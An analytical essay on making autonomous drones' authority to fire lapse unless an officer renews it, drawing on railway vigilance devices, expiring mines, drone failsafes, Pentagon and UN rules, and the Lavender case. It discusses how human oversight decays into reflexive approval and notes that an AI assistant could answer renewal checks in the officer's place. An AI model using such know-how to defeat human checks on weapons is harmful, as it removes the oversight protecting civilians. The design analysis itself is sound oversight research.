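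Vigilance devices do not let a driver build up time by renewing in advance. A German driver who releases the pedal after ten seconds starts a new 30-second period and loses the 20 seconds he had left, so he never has more than 30 seconds, however often he presses. The horn sequencer at Hoxie came closest to renewal in advance, and the American regulator treated its resets as a defect.

An emergency override has much better railway precedents. In American rail yards, an operator's remote-control unit applies the emergency brake if it tilts too far, because the operator may have fallen. Some units have a bypass for an operator who needs to lean over. The rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the bypass to switch off within 60 seconds unless the operator reactivates it. The bypass suspends only the tilt protection, and the operator's alertness device keeps running. A military override could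 likewise last for one interval and then end automatically.

Another safeguard is the British rule for isolating a vigilance device, which replaces the device with a second person who can stop the train. An army could require a second officer to watch the road while the override was in force. But a train guard can reach a brake valve, whereas the second officer would depend on the same radio link as the first, so neither could stop the drones if the link failed.

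The same problem affects the override. A commander with another transmitter could send it during a computer fault at the control station, but not during jamming, when he would want it most. An override that worked during jamming would have to be loaded into the drones before takeoff, as a standing instruction to keep firing if the link failed.

Designers might try to narrow that instruction so that the drones keep their authority only when they detect jamming. A receiver can often distinguish jamming from silence, because a jammer fills the channel with noise. But if an officer died during the jamming, or saw the refugees and decided not to renew, the drones would still receive the same noise and go on attacking.

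## Which weapons already lose authority when no signal arrives?

Test missiles already end their flight and ordinary drones go home when a signal stops, and scattered mines destroy themselves when a clock runs out. A person seldom renews the signal or restarts the clock. A transmitter or computer usually sends the signal automatically, and it shows only that the link works. The clearest exception is an American mine that destroys itself within about four hours unless a soldier restarts its clock.

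### Destroying a missile that goes silent

A test range has to stop a stray missile or drone before it reaches a town. Engineers therefore fit a flight termination system, in which an onboard radio receiver can set off an explosive charge or cut the engine. If the vehicle strays, a safety officer on the ground sends a coded command to end the flight. This kill switch fails if the command cannot get through, so in some systems the ground station also transmits a continuous signal, and the system ends the flight automatically if the receiver loses that signal for longer than a preset time.

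American ranges share a design standard for this equipment, the Range Safety Group's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (US Range Commanders Council document 319). The transmitter renews the signal automatically, and the officer has to act only if he wants to destroy the vehicle. If he fainted, the signal and the flight would both continue.

NASA (2023) calls flight termination a "fail-destruct system" rather than a fail-safe one. The systems on commercial uncrewed rockets guard mainly against the charge failing to fire, and have fewer protections against accidental firing. That is sensible when the rocket is empty, but with astronauts aboard, an accidental explosion would leave them no chance to use their escape system. NASA therefore requires that no combination of two faults can set off the charge on a crewed rocket. The priority for the same equipment reverses when people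 are aboard, and armed systems raise a similar problem.

### Drones that lose their link

PX4 is a free autopilot program that many drone makers and researchers use. During flight, ground-station software sends the drone a heartbeat signal about once a second. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, normally ten seconds, the drone can hold its position, return, land, switch off its motors or terminate the flight, according to PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*. The owner chooses one of these actions or none. An undated list of PX4 settings gives "none" as the default, probably because many drones fly planned routes without a data link.

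A separate timer covers the pilot's steering handset. It normally waits only half a second, because the drone keeps following the last stick position until the timer runs out. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel ten metres in that time. The drone then hovers for a few seconds in case the connection returns. PX4 suggests a longer wait for long-range flights, so that brief losses do not send the drone home. Owners can also set the drone to ignore the loss of the handset signal during a planned mission.

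ArduPilot, the other widely used open autopilot, normally waits five seconds after a multi-rotor drone loses the ground-station heartbeat before responding, but recent versions leave this response off until the owner enables it. Manufacturers can choose to turn such a response on by default. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page in the drone maker DeltaQuad's manual, gives a default of returning after 60 seconds, by which time a drone flying at 20 metres a second would have covered 1.2 kilometres.

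PX4 also lets an owner set a maximum flight time, after which the drone returns even if the link is working, but PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists this limit as disabled by default.

These settings control where the drone flies and don't affect weapons. Large armed drones such as the American Reaper have not needed a separate limit on firing, because a crew member orders each shot over the radio link. If the link fails, the aircraft flies a preset route and cannot attack. An autonomous drone can fire without the link, so its designers have to decide what ends its authority to fire.

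### Mines that expire

A mine cannot detect the end of a war, so the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery can stay active. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that permanently disables it, such as a battery that runs flat. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

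A field of 1,000 mines could therefore contain 100 live ones after a month and one after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in only 1% of the mines that outlast the first deadline:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

These are design requirements, and mines in the field may do worse. Renewable authority would need a similar limit on its failure rate. If authority failed to lapse in 10% of the 200 drones in the earlier example, 20 could still attack after their time ran out. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one drone staying armed when the whole force's authority lapsed would be a little under one in five.

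An older treaty, the Hague Convention VIII of 1907, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. In effect, the mines may keep their authority for up to an hour after control ends. Nobody renews the authority of either kind of mine.

The US Army has fielded mines whose active life a soldier can renew. Its Modular Pack Mine System is a portable dispenser that scatters 21 mines on a soldier's radio command. The mines have a nominal life of four hours and begin to destroy themselves after three hours and 12 minutes. According to the Army's 1998 field manual *Mine/Countermine Operations*, the soldier can restart the clock by radio up to three times, which keeps the minefield in place for about 13 hours. He can also destroy the mines early if his own side needs to cross.

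In this system the authority lapses unless a soldier renews it, and he cannot renew it indefinitely. Railway vigilance devices have no such limit. If the soldier died just after restarting the clock, however, some mines could remain live for almost four hours. The radio command also works whether or not he has looked at the minefield, so it has the same weakness as the drone officer's button.

### The Pentagon's rule

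Scharre reads US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, as ruling out weapons with no time limit. The directive requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or seek further input from an operator before continuing.

Under the second option, a human renews the weapon's authority, but the weapon requests this only when its limits are about to run out. The directive sets no maximum time, so a commander who intended an engagement to last all night could comply without renewing once.

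The directive deals with lost links separately. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a human has selected. If one is on an uncrewed vehicle and communications fail, it may not choose new targets itself, but it may still attack those that an authorized operator had already selected.

The directive appears to be still in force in late 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the Pentagon's definitions, which implies they were current. The directive is a weaker safeguard than a law because the department's leaders can rewrite it without Congress. Schiff's bill would write a stricter version of the time limit into law.

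### What the UN talks settled

On 4 September 2026 the UN expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a future instrument on autonomous weapons. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented them to diplomats the following week. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements require human judgement and control, with measures for exercising it. He mentioned no maximum duration or duty to renew.

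The CCW GGE LAWS draft of the previous December set limits on duration and engagements but gave no figures, so authority lasting either ten minutes or ten days could have complied. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the final report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks.

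A weapon whose authority to fire must be renewed can still fit the group's description of an autonomous weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the description depends on whether a system can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator, so a drone that can do this for ten minutes between renewals would still fit.

States disagreed about how much supervision the text requires. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Türkiye said the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use and allows autonomous functions within limits a human authorized earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". Russia accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to choose its form. Under either reading, an army could adopt renewable authority to fire or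 do without it.

JURIST reports that the United States and Russia were among the powers that blocked treaty negotiations at the November review conference, although campaigners had counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiations. For now, states will set their own time limits within the existing laws of war.

### A live link and a decision

The existing cases differ most in who or what does the renewing.

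| System | What renews it | What happens at the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Test missile that acts on silence | A transmitter, continuously | The missile ends its own flight |
| PX4 drone, if the owner enables the response | Ground-station software, about once a second | The drone hovers, returns, lands or ends its flight |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | Nothing | The mine destroys itself within 30 days |
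| Modular Pack Mine System | A soldier, up to three times | The mines destroy themselves |
| Weapon under Directive 3000.09 | An operator, if the weapon requests input | The weapon ends the engagement |

If the officer in the drone example died at her desk, a ground station like PX4's would keep sending heartbeats, and the drones would go on attacking. To stop them, the army would need a second timer that only her own decision could restart. The radio-controlled locomotives in American yards already have both timers.

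The decision timer limits how old her judgement can get, and the link timer protects her power to change her mind. If she renews for ten minutes and jamming cuts the link two minutes later, her decision is still recent, but she can no longer withdraw it.

An army could let the drones use the remaining eight minutes, or end their authority soon after the link fails. Ending it early is safer for people on the road, but it lets an enemy with a jammer disarm the drones sooner, and a poor link would again cause false lapses. The case for the stricter rule is strong where civilians could arrive within minutes. On the open sea, where the officer can see that there are no other ships for many kilometres, her last decision would stay sound for longer.

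The case is simpler when the link works but the officer does not renew the drones' authority. They should lose it when the ten minutes end. An automatic heartbeat would wrongly extend their authority, because it sends renewals without a decision from her.

### When holding fire is the dangerous choice

Stopping is usually the safe state for a train, but there are exceptions. In November 1972 a Japanese express caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel, and the crew stopped it there, as the rules required. Thirty people died. Japanese railways later changed their rules so that a burning train would keep going until it had left the tunnel.

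Holding fire suits the drones over the road because nobody is aboard them. The army misses the chance to hit some vehicles and perhaps loses some drones. The loss is greater if the drones are covering troops, who might be overrun while the officer's message fails to get through.

A gun that defends a ship against missiles is a harder case. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar first detects it 15 kilometres away, the crew has 50 seconds before it hits. An officer who needed ten seconds to restore a lapsed authority would use a fifth of that time. If an earlier missile had killed her, the gun would not fire at the next one. A missed signal could instead summon another officer, as the watch alarm on a ship's bridge does, while the gun kept its authority to shoot at incoming missiles.

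### Returning home

A drone that returns home when it loses its signal can also be made to hold fire. Returning home would not by itself make anyone safer, because a drone that kept its authority to fire could attack anything along the way.

If the drones go home too early, the army loses its view of the road just when the officer may be trying to regain contact, and an enemy who follows them may find the people who launched them. If they turned back immediately, an enemy could send all 200 home by jamming for a few minutes. PX4's pause before it acts suggests a better sequence. The drones could lose their authority to fire first, keep watching the road, and turn back only after a much longer silence or when their batteries run low. Many small attack drones carry a warhead into the target and cannot land safely, so their last step might be to crash in an empty area chosen before launch.

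### Firing only in self-defence

Under Türkiye's reading of the UN text, a weapon could still be allowed to defend itself after its other authority to fire had lapsed. This is reasonable for a system that protects people, but less so for a drone with nobody aboard, which would be killing people to save equipment. It also gives the machine back a judgement that renewal was meant to keep with the officer. If a farmer fired a rifle at a drone over his field, the drone would have to decide whether he was an attacker. The exception could also grow, since a drone that kept flying over enemy positions would draw fire and so regain permission to shoot.

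Trained people with poor communications have made fatal mistakes under similar rules. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery, and the soldiers fired in self-defence. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the soldiers with a poorer picture of the airspace. A cut link would leave an automated weapon similarly short of information, with no soldiers to question the computer's classification. An army that wants a self-defence exception would do better to limit it to incoming shells, rockets and similar objects that carry nobody, and to places where friendly aircraft do not fly.

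### Finishing an engagement

An attack that stops halfway can leave a damaged tank still able to fire, so some allowance for finishing an engagement seems necessary. The length of that allowance depends on what counts as one engagement. If it means a missile already in the air, the allowance adds about 20 seconds, the flight time in the earlier example. If it means a whole convoy of 40 vehicles, drones striking one every 20 seconds could keep attacking for more than 13 minutes after the lapse, longer than the interval itself.

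Both the American and the UN texts contain a middle position. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon that has lost its link attack only targets an operator had already selected. In the same session at which Türkiye spoke, In den Bosch distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system itself chooses. Under a rule like this, the drones could finish attacking a column that the officer had picked out on her screen, but could not start on another group of trucks only because it matched the description "military vehicles".

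This is better than letting the drones define the engagement, because a human has judged the target. But her judgement can go out of date here too. If the column stopped beside a crowd of refugees after the link failed, the drones would still have her permission to attack it. An army could reduce that risk by letting the drones complete only the shots they had already fired, though part of the column might then escape.

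## Can renewal be designed so that a reflex is not enough?

Designers can make renewal harder to do by reflex, but they cannot guarantee that it involves judgement. American accident investigators spent 11 years asking for a vigilance device that a driver could not reset without thinking, and gave up after concluding that no such device existed. Railways turned instead to systems that stop a train at a limit whatever state the driver is in. An army could do something similar by limiting where and how often its drones may attack. It could also question the officer renewing their authority about the road and test whether she refuses bad renewals, though both would take up her time.

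### The search for a cognitive alerter

In a 1991 letter about the Sugar Valley collision, the National Transportation Safety Board explained that a sleeping driver could recognise an alerter's familiar light or sound and reset it with a familiar movement. The alerter's light began to flicker about ten seconds before the alarm, brightly enough in a dark cab to show through closed eyelids. Touching the wiper switch was enough to reset the timer.

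The board wanted an alerter that required thought but, unlike older ones, did not interfere with driving. In recommendation R-91-26, it asked the Federal Railroad Administration to explore what the best alerter would be like.

The regulator awarded two contracts for proposals to modify existing alerters so that a reflex could not reset them. It approved money for a prototype, but the contractor withdrew because it thought the market was too small. The regulator blamed its own public support for positive train separation, a forerunner of positive train control, for making a better alerter look like a poor investment. In 1997 it declined to spend more on modifying alerters. The National Transportation Safety Board replied that train separation would not be widespread enough to replace alerters for the foreseeable future. The Board was right, since positive train control did not cover all the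 required main lines until the end of 2020.

In July 1997 a Union Pacific driver probably fell asleep while his train, which had no alerter, was running through a siding near Delia, Kansas. The train took more than nine minutes to run through the siding, then passed a stop signal and hit another train, killing him. In response, the board asked the regulator to require a "cognitive alerter" on every locomotive that ran on lines without train separation (recommendation R-99-53), and asked Union Pacific to install them (R-99-59).

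Union Pacific replied that its new alerters were already cognitive, though not optimally so, and that nobody sold anything more sophisticated. The National Transportation Safety Board accepted this in 2001. The regulator required only that passenger trains have a working alerter or dead-man's switch. In August 2002 the board closed recommendation R-99-53 after concluding that the device it had envisioned did not exist. By 2007, according to the board, new alerters still required about the same level of thought. It now asked only for ordinary alerters on leading locomotives where there was no positive train control.

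The idea failed because it had no customer, before anyone had shown that it could not work. An army would be its own customer and could pay for a prototype. In the one encouraging result, drivers closed their eyes less at night when an alerter gave them a simple mental task. That is evidence about staying awake, and it doesn't show that the task made them think about the track.

In Australia, the inquiry into the Beresfield collision also favoured a more demanding device. The crew had renewed twice between two signals they missed. The New South Wales Department of Transport suggested a device that required one of a range of specific responses, chosen at random, without distracting the driver much. It thought a device that recognised caution and stop signals would be better still. The brakes would come on unless the driver explicitly acknowledged each of these signals.

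### A warning tied to the signal

Britain already had a device much like that. Its Automatic Warning System (AWS) prompts the driver as he approaches a signal, not when a timer runs out. A bell sounds in the cab if the signal is green. If it is double yellow, yellow or red, a horn sounds and he has three seconds to press a button, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). If he does not, the brakes come on. After he presses the button, a disc on his desk turns black and yellow as a reminder.

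Drivers came to press the button automatically. For *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 British drivers, and 155 of them (56%) said they had at some time cancelled a warning that way, most only a few times. The researchers also examined data recorded on a train with one driver on one day. On seven of the 11 occasions when the horn sounded, he was already pressing the button, probably because he had seen the magnet between the rails that triggers the system. When he waited for the horn, he took 0.6 seconds on average to respond. These recordings illustrate the habit but don't show how common it is.

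A driver who presses fast may still be paying attention, because he may have seen the signal as well as the magnet. Many warnings also require no action beyond the press. In five of the 11 cases the driver accelerated as he cancelled or just afterwards, which McLeod and colleagues consider mostly legitimate. But drivers who usually need only to press will get used to doing nothing else. *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, by McLeod, Walker and colleagues, recounts a railway writer's 1965 prediction that frequent cancelling in heavy traffic could become a reflex.

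The horn also has too many meanings. It can sound for three kinds of signal, speed restrictions and some level crossings, so a driver can cancel it correctly while thinking of the wrong hazard. In British incident records from 1996 to 2002, the most common recorded cause of passing a red signal was failure to respond to a caution signal. In those cases the driver had cancelled the warning properly and then misread the situation. In 2007 a driver near Didcot cancelled two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal ahead, and his train narrowly avoided a collision, according to RAIB (2008), Britain's rail accident investigator.

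Brisbane's suburban trains use the same system. In May 2023 one passed a red signal by about 64 metres. The driver, who had just had a sneezing fit, had acknowledged the alarm promptly but could not remember doing so. The ATSB (2025), Australia's transport safety investigator, concluded that the many identical alarms earlier in the journey had probably influenced the response. The driver had even acknowledged the beeps for a green signal, which need no acknowledgement. The ATSB's *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)* reports that after a similar case in 2018, the railway's own investigators thought the driver had probably acknowledged the alarm unconsciously.

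The railway made the alarm for restrictive signals louder than the sound for green ones. This did not help drivers tell red from yellow. The ATSB's *Automatic warning system alert limitations* lists the problem as closed but "not addressed", because changing the equipment would be so difficult.

Even when a prompt is tied to a real event, the officer can answer it by reflex if the same press answers every prompt. If she pressed one button for an empty road, a new convoy and a stalled bus, she could learn to press it without checking which one was there. An experimental British system, Pro-Active AWS, required the driver to indicate which signal was coming up. McLeod and colleagues note that an occasional message requiring an answer can often prevent the loss of attention that comes with long watches, although they give no results for this system.

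### Questions about the road

A control station could work like Pro-Active AWS and show the officer a different question at each renewal, such as how many vehicles are on the bridge, which way the column is moving or whether anyone is on foot near the crossroads. The answers should change often enough that she has to look. If a question had four choices, an officer who guessed would fail three times out of four on average.

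Questions about the video would also protect against a partial loss of the link. A renewal takes much less data than video, so a weak link might still carry her renewal to the drones after it had stopped carrying their video to her. With a plain button, she could renew authority over a road she could no longer see. The short program that pressed the button for her couldn't answer the questions, but an AI assistant watching the same video could.

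Somebody has to know the right answer. If the drones' software marked the questions, an officer who correctly identified a bus would fail if the software had classified it as a military truck. She would soon learn to give the software's answer, which would defeat the purpose of asking a human. The software could safely mark simple counts of moving objects. For anything that depends on what the objects are, a colleague could set the question from the video, or the officer and a colleague could both look again when there is a disagreement.

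A correct answer shows that she has seen the road, but she could count 12 people at the crossroads, enter "12" and renew without judging what she saw. The question only ensures that she has the relevant facts in front of her when she decides.

An army could also require her to report what the drones have done since the last renewal, including what they hit and who was nearby. After an attack, this would make her look at the result before she allowed another. On a quiet night, though, the correct report would be "nothing" every ten minutes, and she could enter that by reflex. It would make more sense to require a report only after an attack.

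The railway evidence for spoken or written reports is weak. Queensland Rail trains its drivers to talk themselves through risky situations aloud, and this procedure already applied to the Brisbane driver who passed the red signal in 2023. That case is a poor test because the driver was having a sneezing fit, which makes it hard to talk. The railway has since been reviewing whether the AWS alarm should prompt drivers to start talking, but the ATSB did not think this or the railway's other measures solved the problem.

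### Watching the officer

The control station could monitor her eyes instead of asking her anything. Dunn and colleagues tried this with nine train drivers in the July 2026 study, using long, nonstop simulated night runs designed to tire and bore them.

The camera tracked drivers' heads well for at least 85% of every run, but it tracked their pupils poorly for more than half the time. It once lost a driver's face for 267 seconds, the longest such gap. It could not distinguish a driver who had stood up from one who had collapsed out of view. Stopping the train whenever the camera lost a face would therefore cause false stops when fit drivers stretched their legs, but allowing losses that long could leave a collapsed driver on the floor for four minutes before the system responded.

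The camera also recorded 64 spells of inattention longer than ten seconds. Of these, 58 came from the five drivers who wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers suspect that the two systems' infrared lights interfered with each other. The glasses recorded one driver's eyes as closed for over three minutes, but video showed that the glasses had probably slipped. Three of the ten runs produced no usable glasses data because of technical problems such as a frozen laptop.

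Dunn and colleagues judged both systems unready for a real cab because of such errors and gaps in the data. Nine people are enough to expose such faults but too few to measure how often a better system would fail.

Renewal every ten minutes would be less demanding. The station could refuse a renewal unless the camera had seen the officer look at the video for at least 15 of the previous 60 seconds. Gaps at other times would not matter, and she would spend no extra time on the device. A steady gaze would still not prove judgement, and she might resent the camera. Dunn and colleagues note that drivers may fear punishment for what the camera records, and an officer might fear that a record of her gaze would be used as evidence against her.

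### Limits that work without attention

Positive train control brakes a train that is about to break a limit, whether or not the driver is paying attention. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) lists collisions, derailments from excessive speed and entry into work zones among the accidents the technology is meant to prevent. It covers nearly 59,000 route miles of American railway, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. Britain supplemented AWS with a simpler system that brakes a train if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast (RAIB, 2023).

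People can still undo the protection. In Britain the new equipment caused many unnecessary stops, and drivers routinely reset it and drove on without calling the signaller. Global Railway Review's *Better safety, not more safety* describes a driver who did this without realising he had passed a red signal where two tracks merged into one. Only an alert signaller with a radio prevented a head-on collision. The rulebook was then changed to cover stops triggered by the equipment specifically.

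Drivers can also rely on the system too much. In a 2026 notice, the Federal Railroad Administration discusses collisions at "restricted speed", which requires a driver to go slowly enough to stop for whatever he sees. Two, in February and March 2024, happened at 12 and 13 mph. The regulator's preliminary list of common factors includes excessive reliance on positive train control.

For the drones, the equivalent would be a limit on where they can fire and how many attacks they can make. The officer might authorize no more than three attacks, all on one two-kilometre stretch of road. A drone outside that stretch could not fire, and none could fire after the third attack, even if the officer had fallen asleep. Renewing would take almost no extra work, but someone would have to plan the limits, and the army could not attack targets just outside the stretch.

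The counter needs a second limit, on attacks across the whole mission. If each renewal restored three attacks, an officer who renewed by reflex 48 times in a shift could authorize 144 attacks. The mission limit could be, say, 12, and only a fresh decision by her commander could raise it. The drones would also have to share the count. If each of 200 drones kept its own count of three, together they could make 600 attacks. Since jamming might stop them from comparing counts, the safest method would be to choose three drones in advance and authorize each to make one attack.

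The map is only as good as the drone's knowledge of its own position. Suppose that the permitted strip is 2,000 metres long and 400 metres wide, and that jamming of satellite navigation leaves the drones unsure of a target's position by 100 metres. To be certain of staying inside, they would have to keep 100 metres from every edge:

(2000 − 200) × (400 − 200) = 360,000 square metres

That is 45% of the original strip. With an uncertainty of 200 metres, nothing would be left.

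A railway limit also responds to new danger, which a limit drawn on a map would not do. When a train stops on the line, track equipment detects it and turns the signal behind it red. No such equipment detects a bus full of civilians entering the stretch of road where attacks are permitted. The limits would cap the number of attacks that a careless renewal could allow, but a person would still have to notice that civilians had entered the area.

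### A second officer

An army might ask two officers to renew the authority together, so that one could catch the other's mistake. On the railways, though, a second person has often failed to help. The National Transportation Safety Board wrote in its 2007 letter that a second crew member is "no assurance" against incapacity or inattention caused by fatigue.

Either the driver or the observer could reset the Beresfield device, so one man's press could hide that the other had stopped paying attention. The inquiry saw no compelling reason to let the observer reset it, since he could not drive from his seat. It also noted that the two had worked together for five or six years, and warned that each member of a long-standing pair may rely partly on the other to stay vigilant. It had no evidence that this had happened at Beresfield, but it recommended the airline practice of changing crews often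 and giving each person precise duties.

Two-person renewal should therefore require both officers to approve. Suppose that each would wrongly approve 30% of bad renewals. If they judge independently, both approve only 9%:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

But suppose the second officer sees the first one's answer, copies it eight times out of ten and judges for herself only the other two times. Then bad renewals pass 26% of the time:

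0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.26

Almost all the benefit is gone. To keep it, the army would have to put the officers in separate rooms, hide each one's answer from the other, and stagger their shifts so that they did not get tired at the same time. Hiding the answers would also keep a junior officer from deferring to a senior one.

Requiring two officers to renew would also cause more false lapses. If a fit officer misses one renewal in 100, a single officer causes a false lapse about every two shifts, and a pair causes one almost every shift.

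### Tests that the officer should refuse

An officer might renew all night without meeting a case in which she ought to refuse, so nobody would know whether she could recognise one. An army could test this by occasionally prompting her to renew while her station displays a recorded or simulated scene in which she should refuse, perhaps one with refugees on the road. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags.

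The number of tests needed follows from a short calculation. If the officer would wrongly approve a fraction p of bad renewals, the chance that she correctly refuses n tests in a row is:

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in ten, she has a 5.2% chance of passing 28 tests in a row and a 4.7% chance of passing 29. An army therefore needs 29 correct refusals in a row to show with 95% confidence that she would approve fewer than one in ten bad renewals. It needs 299 to show that she would approve fewer than one in 100.

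With one test for every 20 renewals, she would face about 2.4 tests in an eight-hour shift, so 29 tests would take about 12 shifts and 299 tests about 125 shifts. The standard is also hard on good officers, because one who wrongly approves only 5% of bad renewals has a 23% chance of getting through 29 tests without a mistake. If the army allowed one mistake, it would need 46 tests for the same confidence.

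The result applies only to tests like the ones she took. Her response to refugees in plain view at noon reveals little about how she would respond to a single bus in the rain at four in the morning, so the tests would have to vary the scene and the hour. An officer who refused every renewal would pass every test but leave the drones useless, so the army would also have to count how often she refused renewals she should have granted.

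Showing the operator a false scene on a working control station is risky, because a real bus might reach the road while she is looking at simulated refugees. The station could reduce this risk by running each test just after a real renewal, keeping the live video on a second screen, and displaying a notice that it was a test as soon as she answers. If she wrongly approves renewal during a test, the station could suspend the drones' authority to fire until she has examined the real road.

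These tests come closer than any other remedy to measuring judgement, because she has to decide as well as see. They would also give her a reason to look carefully at every request, since any one might be a test. She might still learn to recognise the tests, for instance if the recorded video was sharper than the live feed.

### The cost in time

The table estimates how much time each design would take in an eight-hour shift with renewal every ten minutes. The task times are assumptions.

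| Design | Time for each use | One group of drones | Six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain button | 3 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Question about the road | 20 seconds | 16 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Report at every renewal | 45 seconds | 36 minutes | 216 minutes |
| Report only after an attack, with four attacks per group | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Camera check | None | None | None |
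| Planning limits on area and attacks | 10 minutes per group | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Second officer answering the same question | 20 seconds | 16 minutes of the second officer's time | 96 minutes of the second officer's time |
| Refusal tests, one for every 20 renewals | 1 minute | 2.4 minutes | 14 minutes |

With one group of drones, an officer could answer the questions, report after attacks, plan the limits and take the tests in about 36 minutes. With six groups, this would take more than three and a half hours, or 45% of her shift. A question about one road would also often interrupt her while she was watching another. An army that wanted renewal to require more than a reflex would probably have to give each officer fewer drones.

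Shortening the interval would quickly make the questions impractical. If asked every minute, they would take 160 minutes of an eight-hour shift for one group and 16 hours for six.

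## Would a commander's renewal be a judgement or a reflex?

Most of a commander's renewals would probably be reflexes, because nearly all of them would be correct, and people who approve a long run of harmless requests tend to stop checking. In the closest experiment, paid software testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted among routine ones. A reflexive renewal is a poor guard against mistakes, but it can still guard against someone who seizes command, because whoever has the power to renew that person's authority can let it lapse.

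### An officer who is wide awake

A vigilance device guards against a driver who has stopped functioning. A driver who is awake almost always wants to stop at a red signal, since he would be among the first to die in a crash. But an officer could pass any test of alertness and still be wrong about who is on the road, be carrying out an unlawful order, or have taken her seat at the console in a coup.

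She also has less evidence to judge by than a driver, who sees the line through his own window and controls one train. She knows the road through video, maps and messages, some of which the drones' software has already interpreted. If the software marks a bus as a truck on her map, she could think carefully and still renew in error.

She may also have several groups to watch. Devitt distinguishes three problems of responsibility that arise when one person oversees many systems at once, very fast systems or very slow ones. She could face all three in one night, with 200 drones in the air, hours in which nothing happens, and then a convoy that they strike within seconds.

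Other people decide that a train should run before the driver starts work, but the officer has to keep deciding whether to use force at all. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that this choice matters even if the weapon never breaks the law. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack a legitimate target but do not oblige them to. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom to hold back fundamental to human dignity, and object that autonomous weapons would apply force to the full extent the law allows. Exhausted conscripts retreating along the road would still be lawful targets, but an officer who saw them could let the drones' authority lapse. She would never make that choice if she renewed the authority by reflex.

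Some critics would reject periodic renewal even from an attentive officer. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, rank human involvement on five levels. At the first, a human selects each target and starts each attack. At the fourth, the machine does both while a human supervises and can abort. At the fifth, the machine attacks without any human involvement after it is activated, and they consider this incompatible with meaningful control.

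Between renewals, the drones would be at the fourth level while the officer was watching through a working link, and at the fifth whenever she looked away or the link failed. Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept the fourth level for defending occupied sites and vehicles. For weapons that loiter or swarm, they want a human to choose the targets.

### What a rote renewal is worth

Suppose that 1% of intervals should not go ahead, perhaps because civilians have reached the road. An attentive officer refuses 95% of these and never refuses a good one, while a rote renewal lets everything through. The share of renewed intervals that are bad is:

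B = b(1 − ac) / (1 − abc)

Here b is the share of all intervals that are bad, a is the share of renewals the officer makes attentively, and c is the share of bad intervals she catches when attentive. If she is always attentive, B is 0.0005 / 0.9905, or 0.05%. If nine renewals in ten are rote, a falls to 0.1 and B rises to 0.9%, close to the 1% it would be with no check.

The table applies the same assumptions to 100 eight-hour shifts with renewal every ten minutes. That makes 4,800 requests, of which 48 are bad.

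| Renewals made attentively | Bad intervals refused | Bad intervals renewed | Bad share of renewed intervals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.6 | 2.4 | 0.05% | 99.05% |
| Half | 22.8 | 25.2 | 0.53% | 99.5% |
| One in ten | 4.6 | 43.4 | 0.91% | 99.9% |
| None | 0 | 48 | 1% | 100% |

The approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, although the worst officer lets through 20 times as many bad intervals as the best. A high approval rate therefore does not prove inattention, because most of the requests may have been good. In a single shift of 48 requests, the fully attentive officer has a 63% chance of refusing nothing, and the officer who is attentive one time in ten has a 96% chance. An officer's commander could learn little from such a shift and would need to plant test requests.

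The calculation also assumes that her attentive moments fall at random. She would catch more than the formula predicts if she tended to look up when something odd appeared on the screen, and less if she were least attentive when busy or tired.

### Target reviews in Gaza

The closest military evidence concerns officers who approved targets one by one. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. According to one of his sources, in a summary published by Longreads (2024), staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". They spent about 20 seconds checking that each target was male before authorizing a bombing.

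According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 by how many characteristics they matched, and its list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point. The sources said Israeli intelligence knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. Fortune could not verify their accounts, and Abraham's article does not name them.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes per name, the work would take more than 1,500 shifts. An army in a hurry would have a strong motive to keep reviews short, even with a diligent staff.

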